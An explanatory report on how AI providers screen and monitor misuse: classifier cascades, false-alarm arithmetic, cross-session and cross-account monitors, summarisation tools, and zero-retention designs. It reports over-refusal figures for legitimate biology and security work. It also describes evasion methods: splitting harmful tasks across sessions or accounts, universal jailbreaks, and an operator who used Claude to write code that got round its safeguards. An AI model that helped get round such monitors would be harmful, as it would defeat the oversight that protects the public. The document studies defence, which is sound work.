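OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade that first checks the topic of the conversation. Fast classifiers, some reading text and others reading activations, detect whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a second model trained to reason about safety rules compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead. Screening for topic first flags a message even if its motive is well disguised, as long as the subject is recognisable, but it also sends a great deal of ordinary science to the second stage.

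For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds probes that can interrupt a reply. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while the safety model checks it. The reply then either continues or stops. An innocent user may notice only a short delay, so the probes can be more sensitive than if each flag ended the conversation. OpenAI has to retrain the probes for every model, because the same idea produces different activations in different models.

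In OpenAI's own tests, the safety model for GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. But Astra is far more capable at cyber attacks than GPT-5.5, so the same miss rate now lets through help that is more dangerous. OpenAI also relies on several other layers, including the stronger refusals trained into Astra.

OpenAI does not expect any layer to catch everything. It argues in the system card for GPT-5.6 that making a biological weapon should take many exchanges, so one answer slipping through matters less than frequent refusals and bans. If a screen had an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful exchange, someone who needed 20 of them would have almost no chance of avoiding every alarm. But the chances are not independent, because a universal jailbreak, one approach that works across most harmful questions in a domain, may get all 20 past the screen. The argument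 is also weaker for cyber attacks, where a single working exploit may be enough.

### False alarms at the scale of a large service

Misuse made up one in ten thousand exchanges in the earlier example, but it may be far rarer on a large service. Suppose a provider handles 100 million exchanges a day, 100 of them malicious, and its screen has 90% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate. Suppose a second stage then reviews every flag and keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. These figures are hypothetical, although the false positive rate is close to the refusal rate that Anthropic measured.

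| | Malicious exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the screen | 90 | about 50,000 | about 0.2% |
| Kept by the second stage | 81 | about 500 | about 14% |

The screen alone produces more than 500 false alarms for every real one. If each alarm took a person five minutes to review, the first stage would require about 520 full-time reviewers and the second about six. But the second stage also dismisses nine of the 90 real cases the first stage flagged, so recall falls from 90% to 81%.

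The improvement depends on the second stage having information or capability that the first lacked. A second classifier that made the same mistakes as the first would repeat nearly all of the first one's false alarms. Probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so using one to check the other has value beyond the small gain in accuracy.

The same two stages would have a precision of about 62% if there were 1,000 malicious exchanges a day instead of 100, and under 2% if there were ten. So a provider that finds only a few real cases among its alarms can't tell from this alone whether its detector is poor or misuse is rare.

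An average false positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose life scientists account for one in every thousand exchanges, or 100,000 a day, and half the false alarms fall on them. The screen would then wrongly flag a quarter of their exchanges, 25,000 a day, while the overall rate stayed at 0.05%. These numbers are invented too, but it is realistic for false alarms to fall disproportionately on scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

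### What to do with a flag

A precision of 0.2% is far too low to justify banning a customer or calling the police, but it may be good enough for blocking a single reply. In the example, blocking on the first flag would interrupt one harmless exchange in 2,000, which most users would rarely notice. A provider can tolerate more false alarms when the response is milder, so how sensitive the screen can be depends largely on the response chosen.

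Blocking an exchange prevents the harm immediately, but an attacker can see that the request was caught and try different wording until something gets through. An innocent researcher whose request is blocked often can't find out which word or topic triggered the block.

Passing a request to a weaker model, as Claude Fable 5 did with almost all biology questions at its launch, is less disruptive than refusing it. A student could still get an answer, while someone with bad intentions got no more than the weaker model could offer. This lets the provider set a wide safety margin, but only as long as the weaker model is too weak to be dangerous. For professionals who pay for the best model's ability in that field, a weaker model's answer is little better than a refusal.

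If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it makes the model refuse a broader range of cyber requests and gives its monitors more of the surrounding conversation. The same question can then get a full answer on one account and a refusal on another. This spares most users the stricter treatment, provided that the risk assessment is right, but it gives a determined attacker a reason to keep opening new accounts.

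A provider can also let the reply through and record the flag for later review. The user notices nothing, so a false alarm takes up only the reviewer's time, and a real attacker gets no hint to change approach. Recording suits weak signals that mean little until several accumulate. However, it doesn't stop misuse as it happens, and attackers who need only three hours to take over a company's cloud systems may finish before anyone reads the record. Providers therefore use it in addition to live blocking. In a risk report on its models, Anthropic lists offline monitoring separately from its real-time classifiers.

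### Complaints from legitimate users

People with legitimate reasons to work on biology or security encounter these safeguards far more often than the average user. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier after the backlash over Fable 5, and the company approved Helton's application to do dual-use security work.

OpenAI warned users before Astra's launch that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. It added that this might happen in tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity, or when an agent ran for a long time. The company expected the checks to disrupt users more at first than it ultimately wanted, and promised to adjust the safeguards and widen access for vetted defenders.

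Defenders write demonstration exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. OpenAI's own tests suggest that its standard safeguards block nearly all of this work for defenders without approved access. Astra completed only 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks with those safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access arrangement for approved defenders.

In biology, the model's own training causes some of the friction. In OpenAI's tests, Astra gave safe responses to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless prompts, up from 1.1%. Doubling the false refusals may be a reasonable trade-off for removing almost all of the failures on the worst prompts, but OpenAI is making that decision on behalf of the researchers whose harmless prompts are refused.

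Providers cannot take every complaint about refusals at face value. In May 2026, Anthropic found a covert platform for life scientists whose operator had used Claude to write code for getting around its safeguards, and had described the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals. A legitimate laboratory might use the same words. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not determine whether the research it had disrupted was legitimate, and that it erred on the side of caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences.

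### The bird flu researcher

One of these cases is a rare example of a screen working on a real, persistent user. The bird flu researcher Anthropic discovered in May 2026 had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, working on how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the respiratory tract. Related viruses have killed roughly half of people with confirmed infections, but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person.

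Such research could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain, or lead to a laboratory accident. In its September 2026 account, Anthropic judged that the plan, though at a very early stage, involved a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The researcher worked at a credible institution, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

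Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models. All of the researcher's exchanges took place on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concludes that the classifiers forced the researcher to use weaker models and so limited the uplift. This is plausible, but Anthropic does not report how often the researcher tried a stronger model and was blocked, which would be the most direct evidence.

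The estimate of the uplift also comes from Anthropic alone. Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical, but the list includes data analysis and study design, which many scientists would consider central to their work. The stronger argument is that neither model can do biology at an expert level, so an experienced virologist would have gained much less from them than from a current top model.

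The classifiers did not stop the research, which continued for weeks on weaker models with weaker safeguards until Anthropic found and banned the account. The researcher's group probably also had samples of the virus, which no restriction on a chatbot could affect.

Confining someone to a weak model also protects less over time, because even the cheapest models improve. OpenAI, too, matches the safeguards on each GPT-5.6 model to that model's abilities. Both companies therefore have to reassess their smaller models regularly and extend the stricter screening to each one before it can give an expert meaningful help.

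A provider also cannot confine anyone to its own products. After Anthropic banned the covert platform for life scientists, the platform's operator changed its software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Before deploying the change, the operator tested it with the kind of prompts Claude normally rejects. The test was set to fail if any of them reached Claude.

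## Finding misuse spread over many conversations

A screen that judges one exchange at a time sees little evidence of misuse when every exchange is ordinary. The Russia-based buyer of military and civilian goods, apparently a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, gave Claude tasks that Anthropic calls "individually mundane", such as drafting requests for quotes. Together, these tasks formed a scheme to move restricted goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, probably to Russian government and defence customers. The buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way to evade European trade controls. Anyone who read a briefing alongside the requests for quotes would have understood their purpose.

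The group in Yemen that used Claude to write rocket guidance software hid its purpose more deliberately. It had three weapons programmes, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but let others through. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, it came back to Claude within hours to find out why.

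Software that steadies a flying vehicle has many civilian uses, so a request for it is only weak evidence of misuse. A detector that keeps a user's earlier conversations can combine weak signals. It can also reinterpret an old request in light of a new one. For example, a request for a flight simulation becomes more suspicious if the same user later asks about a failed rocket test.

Splitting up a task seems to help attackers. In another of Anthropic's cases, an Iranian user was building malware to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into smaller sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured the effect of splitting on nine models with two tasks, a phishing kit and an incendiary device. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half the components.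 The success rate was 18.7% with everything in one message, 26% with the requests spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with each request in a separate session. Splitting made little difference for some models, and two tasks are too few to say how common the weakness is.

### Many weak checks

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, published in 2024 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argued that monitoring could make up for a model that attackers can jailbreak. He assumed that people without top-level expertise would need at least hundreds of answers from a model to build a biological weapon. The provider would need to catch only one of those requests, because it could then ban the person and alert the police.

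Under the proposal, the provider first removes dangerous biology from the main model's training data. Customers who need that knowledge get a separate service, which costs more and requires proof of identity, such as a passport. Several different monitoring models score each exchange on this service, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. If the experts find an attempt to build a weapon, or even to jailbreak the model, the provider bans the customer permanently.

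Suppose the experts have time to read the most suspicious 0.1% of all requests, and that a skilled attacker's harmful request has only a 5% chance of being among them. If the weapon takes 100 requests and each has an independent chance of a flag, then:

chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^100 = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

So a monitor that misses 95% of harmful requests would still catch nearly every attacker who needs to make 100 of them. It would often catch them early, since the chance of at least one flag passes one half at the 14th request.

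The chance of flagging an attacker falls from 79% if they need 30 requests to 40% if they need ten. Greenblatt acknowledged that a model might be dangerous after giving only one to 30 really good answers, but thought this less likely. That judgement dates from the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4. Current models can do far more with one instruction, so an attacker may need fewer requests, although each step an agent takes also gives the monitor something to check.

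The same arithmetic applies to innocent customers. A biologist who makes 1,000 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a flag, has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Banning users on their first flag would therefore eventually remove most heavy users, which is why the proposal needs experts to review flags before anyone is banned.

A large number of attackers would also be a problem. If 200 people tried, and each had a 0.6% chance of avoiding every flag, the chance that at least one got through would be about 70%. Greenblatt proposes that if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to make weapons using the provider's models, the provider would have to shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

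### Testing the assumptions

The weakest assumption is that each request has an independent chance of being flagged. Suppose half of all attackers know a trick that hides everything from the monitor, while each request from the other half has a 10% chance of a flag. The average is still 5% per request. But after 100 requests each, the monitor has caught almost all the attackers who don't know the trick and none of those who do, so the overall chance of catching an attacker is about 50%, instead of the 99.4% that independence would imply. More requests would not raise it above 50%.

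Greenblatt tries to keep the misses independent by making the monitors differ. Some would read only the request or only the reply, and others would get a paraphrase or a copy with parts left out at random. An attacker would have to fool all of them without much practice, because a failed attempt can end in a ban. The design is reasonable, but a provider would have to measure whether the misses are independent enough.

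The calculation also assumes that the attacker is one identifiable person. If someone spread the 100 requests over 20 accounts, the chance of at least one flag would still be 99.4%, but each ban would remove only one account and its five requests. On average, four or five accounts would be flagged, and the attacker could make all five requests from each of the other 15 or so. The passport check is meant to prevent this. Most AI services don't ask for a passport, and stolen or borrowed identities would weaken the check where it exists.

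Finally, a flag has to lead to action before the attacker finishes. An attacker who makes five requests a day reaches the 14th on the third day and the 100th on the 20th, so a week-long review still leaves time to intervene. But an agent can make 100 requests in an hour. Greenblatt suggests pausing access for customers who accumulate several flags until their flags are reviewed. This helps with fast attackers but also interrupts some innocent people's work.

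The proposal accepts more misses for cybercrime. Greenblatt estimated that a provider aiming to keep the damage below $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 criminal requests, at about $1,000 of damage each. He reasoned that models would mostly serve as cheap labour for crimes that paid hackers already commit. That average is a poor guide for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, because a single exploit could cause the full $100 million of damage.

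### How visible is a divided task?

The 5% in Greenblatt's example was an illustration. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test that measures how visible a divided task actually is, along with how much the attacker gains from it. They calculate this gain, the uplift, as a difference between two success rates:

uplift = (success with help from a well-guarded strong model) − (success with a weak, unguarded model alone)

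Measuring this requires questions that weak models usually can't answer and that strong models can answer but refuse to. A strong model adds nothing if a weak model that anyone can download can already answer the question, and there is no safeguard to test if the strong model doesn't refuse. The researchers generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that strong models without strict safeguards answered the same way, safety-trained models refused, and weak models usually got wrong. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

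They measured detectability by comparing fragments of these refused questions with fragments of similar questions that models answer freely. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. A standard safety classifier reached 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on fragments of divided tasks. Training it on examples of both raised the AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks and 0.76 for fragments, so the fragments remained harder to recognise.

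The researchers then built a monitor that judges users instead of single requests. It works in three steps:

1. The trained classifier scores every request for harm.
2. The monitor keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring requests, from a history of between ten and 400.
3. A language model reads those requests together and labels the user as harmful or harmless.

Keeping an account's highest-scoring requests in memory works better than keeping its latest ones, because in a busy account new requests soon push out the old ones. How much this memory helped depended on the model that read it.

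| Model making the judgement | AUC on single requests | AUC on users |
|---|---|---|
| Small safety classifier, trained on divided tasks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Larger general-purpose model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

An AUC of 0.86 means that the monitor ranks a harmless user above a harmful one in about one pair out of seven. When harmful users are very rare, that is far too often to justify bans without further investigation. The test also helped the monitor by assuming that every request could be traced to the right person, which real providers may not be able to do. Even with that advantage, Brown and colleagues found that dividing a task often defeats such monitors.

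Some conversation histories would be ambiguous even to a careful human reader. A man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A recreational shooter could plausibly ask all three questions. Reading them together makes them more suspicious, but it doesn't show what the person intends.

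### Monitors that follow a conversation or keep an inventory

A task divided within one conversation is much easier to catch than one spread over many, because the monitor can read the entire history. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, review several sequential monitors designed for this situation. One accumulates evidence as the dialogue goes on. Another, TurnGate, looks for the earliest reply that would complete a harmful capability, so that the service can withhold only that reply. A third uses one component to track the conversation and another to judge it. These monitors work well when the attacker combines only answers from the history that the monitors can read.

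A monitor that works across sessions needs a rule for what information to keep from each one. Isak and Dressman object to keeping only the most suspicious messages, because a harmless-looking piece may matter weeks later. Their detector, Magnet, records what each user has obtained. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. For phishing, these might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. After each session, a language model reads the replies from Claude or another model, but not the user's requests, and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0).

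Suppose one session produces the form and a later one produces the email. The detector combines the two lists by keeping every 1:

(1, 0, 0) combined with (0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0)

The user now has two of the three components. The inventory doesn't grow when the user repeats a session, or shrink when a session is harmless. The detector flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components of any attack on the list.

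Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 simulated user histories. The percentages they report fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, which gives these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Recall | Harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 75 | 44.6% | 3 |
| Reads the user's 20 most suspicious messages | 121 | 72.0% | 7 |
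| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from looking beyond a single session. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that read 20 messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage was clearer when repeated material cluttered the histories. The other detector's recall fell from 59% to 43% at the highest level of clutter, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

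Six false alarms in 168 harmless histories is a rate of 3.6%, which would put about 36,000 people under suspicion on a service with a million harmless users. The detector ignores what users say about their purpose, so a false cover story cannot fool it. But a company that runs authorised phishing tests for its clients would collect the same components as a criminal, and the detector could not take its legitimate purpose into account. Magnet also recognises only attacks that experts have broken down in advance, and it assumes that each attacker uses a single account.

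### Grouping requests from different users

If an attacker uses several accounts, each user's record may contain only a few harmless-looking pieces. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that an ordinary monitor caught nearly all cyber attacks divided within one conversation, but only about 20% of those divided among accounts, at modest false-alarm rates.

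Their own monitor groups requests by meaning, regardless of who sent them. It gives each new request a suspicion score, then turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this embedding with the centres of existing groups. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Comparing it with a limited number of centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. The monitor keeps the most suspicious requests in each group. When a request looks suspicious, or a group has accumulated enough moderate signals, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

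The researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks while interrupting 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar interruption rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, and both interrupted about 1.5% of harmless conversations. About 99% of requests had almost no delay, because the more compute-intensive reading was rarely needed.

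Catching two-thirds of attacks designed to avoid notice is a useful improvement. But the advantage of grouping shrank as the number of harmless conversations grew, and real traffic contains far more than a hundred of them for each attack. Interrupting 1.5% of harmless conversations would also be a high rate for a public service, since Anthropic's probe system would have refused 0.05% of its real traffic. The monitor might be better for choosing cases to review than for blocking replies.

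It did have one unexpected benefit. People who attacked it during testing reused variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions and accounts, and the grouping brought these variants together. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag a request. Making a single conversation longer helped at first, then made little difference.

*TwinGate* (2026) describes another design for traffic that the provider cannot trace to individual users. The system matches each request with earlier ones that seem to have the same aim, and its decision about one request can affect its decisions about the others. In its developers' tests, it did substantially better than existing defences, both those that keep a memory of earlier requests and those that don't.

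Such matching has limits. Sun and colleagues proved that no monitor working only from the requests can protect reliably with few false refusals if attackers can keep trying under identities the provider can't link. Two unrelated people may ask for the same things as one attacker with two accounts, and the requests don't show who will combine the answers. The provider then needs other evidence, such as signs that one operator runs both accounts.

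### Summaries that people can read

All of these monitors are designed to detect misuse that someone has already described, at least in outline. A provider also has to notice misuse that nobody thought of. Human reviewers are good at this if they don't have to read millions of conversations, and Anthropic has built two systems that condense the conversations for them.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) designed Clio to show how people use Claude without exposing private conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, and the system groups similar descriptions. The model then gives each group a title and summary and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. A reviewer can start from a broad category, such as writing assistance, and open narrower groups within it. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio placed 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000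 conversations cost about $49 at the time.

For general research, Clio removes private details and discards groups that contain too few people. Anthropic relaxes some of these protections for safety work so that a few authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts. Staff then examine the individual accounts, because the company does not ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

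In one such group, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the investigation showed that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude. These cases involved large-scale spam and commercial abuse, the kind of misuse that grouping should find most easily.

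Clio can also reveal mistakes in other detectors, and a reviewer doesn't need a list of possible mistakes beforehand to notice them. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's groups with the results of Anthropic's classifiers and found that the classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit material.

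Clio's main weakness is that it can miss rare misuse. It finds patterns across many conversations, so the conversations of a single person planning an attack may never form a group that anyone notices. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding one example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent. It also excludes some customers, including trusted organisations whose exchanges Anthropic has agreed not to keep.

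Anthropic's other system focuses on individual users. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how the company monitored Claude's new ability to operate a computer. They worried that a single click looks the same whether the user is testing a website or running a click farm that cheats advertisers with thousands of fake clicks.

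The system first summarises each exchange in a few hundred tokens, though the exchange itself can contain hundreds of thousands, including images. The summaries are short enough for a model to read hundreds at once and write a report on what the user has been doing. The report lists possible harms, with a rating of how serious each is, and cites representative exchanges. A human reviewer reads the report first, then checks it against the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

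The model also has instructions to report harms that aren't on its list, so it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst behaviour Anthropic found at that stage was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The company was then starting to use the method for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear activity, where the reports could help experts understand the threats better.

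Human raters judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough to decide whether harm was involved, and 98% complete enough. These rates are excellent for finding a click farm, because a few bad summaries do not hide a pattern repeated in hundreds of exchanges. They are less adequate when the evidence is a single sentence. In a report built from 300 summaries, about six would leave out something important, possibly a detail like the Moscow manager's reference to evading trade controls. The quality of reports about whole users is harder to measure, and Sumers and colleagues published no recall figure for them.

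The two systems are suited to detecting different kinds of misuse. A reviewer using Clio could notice a hundred accounts making the same odd request, while reports on the individual accounts might contain nothing notable. Account reports would probably work better than Clio for detecting a lone weapons engineer who used only one account. Anthropic says it found the Yemeni group through internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but does not say whether either system supplied the lead.

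### Thirty days, 35 research efforts

In biology, Anthropic has also searched by institution. In a 30-day sweep of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it grouped the work into roughly 35 research efforts, some with notable dual-use potential. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

Sorting by project makes the reviewers' task manageable. One reseller's account sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days, too many for a biologist to read carefully. A biologist can study 35 projects, though, and ask what each one's experiments would produce and who would control the results. Those questions make little sense for a single exchange about data analysis.

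However, the sweep began with users whom Anthropic had already connected to particular institutions, so it would miss researchers who hid their employer. A month is also short for a laboratory project, and someone who consulted Claude twice that spring might have left too few exchanges to be recognised as an effort. Anthropic does not say how many accounts or exchanges it examined, so the 35 efforts cannot be used to estimate how common such work is.

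## Keeping records while protecting customers' privacy

Every monitor that links conversations needs a record of them, but many businesses will only use an AI service that keeps no such record. Under zero data retention, as this arrangement is called, the provider processes a request, sends back the reply and stores neither. It can still screen each exchange as it happens. But if two requests sent two weeks apart look suspicious only when read together, the provider can't compare them because it no longer has the first.

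Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of misuse that can go unnoticed without records of past requests. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, and espionage or extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Stolen access keys are also hard to notice without a record of how the real owner normally behaves.

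Customers have good reasons not to let providers store their data. Many must follow rules about who may see legally privileged documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. A provider that stores their data becomes another company they have to audit, write into contracts and disclose to their own customers.

The dispute concerns businesses. Anthropic already stored conversations on its consumer plans, and OpenAI never offered zero retention to ordinary ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

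### From a 30-day rule to a compromise

On 9 June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to require that every request to these models and every reply be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. Anthropic said that its staff could not read the records by default. If an automated system flagged an exchange, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter would record each access. A company could turn on storage for one workspace and keep zero retention for the rest.

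Some users had chosen Amazon Bedrock, which offers many developers' models through Amazon's cloud, because their data never left Amazon. They objected that the new models required them to share it with Anthropic (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models three days after launch because of the export controls, but the storage rule still applied when they returned. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has since taken over the storage on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps the exchanges, does not share them with the model's developer, and may have its own staff review flagged ones.

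On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative, a system for finding patterns of misuse while preserving zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including security chiefs from the largest US banks.

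EFS was not ready, so Anthropic temporarily gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1. This concession runs until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

For nearly three months, some customers could use these models without the monitoring that Anthropic had called necessary in June. Anthropic may have considered large, well-known companies a low risk. It also had a commercial reason to give way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and that it was preparing to go public.

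### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank uses Claude under EFS, and a thief steals an employee's access key. The thief uses it to plan an attack on another company, sending a few harmless-looking requests each day.

Anthropic's classifiers check each request as usual and find nothing to block. The requests and replies then go to storage in the bank's own cloud account, where the bank sets the access rules, keeps the audit log and can encrypt the data with its own keys. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

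An automated system analyses a moving window of this stored traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond their instructions. If it detects the thief, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither the requests nor the replies. The bank's security team can fetch the alert, look up the exchanges in its own storage, and cancel the key. The team then reports back to Anthropic, so nobody there needs to read the exchanges.

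On Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead, and the data never leaves that company's environment. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company to store, read, write and move the data. The customer also has to pay people to review the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned that this work would fall to security teams at regulated firms. Customers under EFS also cannot submit new batches of requests for later processing or run agents on Anthropic's hosting service, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

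### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, would handle the same theft much as EFS does until the alarm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that compare related exchanges stored on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the exchanges on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

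When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff cannot open the exchanges, even flagged ones. A customer who disagrees with a decision can investigate using its own records and choose which of them to show OpenAI in an appeal. For all customers, however, OpenAI keeps for human review any images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report such material.

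OpenAI's current documentation lists the system as an available form of zero retention, which requires customers to set up their own storage. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers on particular models after written notice. In the milder version of this withdrawal, OpenAI keeps exchanges in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reads them unless the law requires it. In the stricter version, OpenAI may store exchanges that its classifiers flag and have staff read them, in order to investigate or prevent severe risks.

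### What each arrangement can find

EFS and Private Safety Processing can both use the customer's storage. The main difference between their published designs is whether the provider automatically learns about an alarm raised by comparing exchanges.

| Arrangement | Patterns a monitor can find | Who can read a flagged exchange | If the customer is the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider storage (Anthropic's 30-day rule) | Across sessions, accounts and customers | Approved staff at the provider or cloud company | The provider can investigate without the customer's help |
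| Customer storage (EFS) | Across one customer's sessions and accounts | The customer's staff | The customer receives the alert about itself |
| Private processing (OpenAI) | Across related exchanges | The customer's staff | OpenAI can act on the category and severity, but cannot check the text |
| No storage | Within a single exchange | Usually nobody | The provider can act on alarms from single exchanges |

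Neither company says in its announcement whether its private system can compare exchanges from different customers. Separate storage and separate encryption keys would make this difficult. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when someone has collected six of the ten components of an attack, and a thief uses API keys stolen from three companies to collect four, three and three. Three monitors that each check one company's records would not raise an alarm, although a provider holding all the records could find the ten components together.

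Storing only part of the traffic creates a similar gap. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the exchanges that a classifier has flagged, whereas it keeps everything sent to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 unless the customer has an exemption. Keeping only flagged exchanges protects most customers' privacy and still shows when someone is flagged repeatedly. But if someone splits a harmful task into pieces and the early ones aren't flagged, the record would lack the exchanges that a later investigation needs most.

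### When the customer is the attacker

Sending the alert to the customer works well for a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief and can tell at once whether the employee was on holiday, which Anthropic could not. A company that exists to hide its users' work has the opposite interest, and under EFS the alert goes to the people it is about. In its announcement, Anthropic does not explain what it would do if a customer ignored an alert or lied about it.

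Anthropic would still have some evidence, because it continues to screen single exchanges and keeps the classifiers' results under zero-retention agreements so that it can enforce its rules. It could see a long series of alarms from one customer even if the text was gone. This does little against someone whose exchanges look harmless individually, which is the case EFS is meant to cover.

OpenAI is better placed against a dishonest customer because it receives the signal whether or not the customer cooperates. But a label such as "cyber, high severity" is weak evidence for cutting off a hospital or a bank. Customers can share exchanges to clear themselves, but a guilty one can leave out any that are incriminating. OpenAI could switch to the version that lets staff read flagged exchanges, but it has promised to give written notice first, which would warn a guilty customer. The notice does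 less damage if the suspect is one employee or client of an honest company.

Both companies reduce the risk by choosing which customers are eligible. A large bank, for example, is unlikely to build a biological weapon. But vetting cannot establish who will later use an account, and one research platform used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its users' exchanges.

### Objections from both sides

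Privacy critics can point out that the protections in the 30-day rule were mostly promises about Anthropic's own conduct. The company could change its policy, a reviewer could misuse access, and a court could order the company to hand over stored data. The tamper-proof log makes abuse by staff easier to discover afterwards, but it doesn't protect against policy changes or court orders. If the provider never holds the data, it is safe from all three risks, at least on the provider's side.

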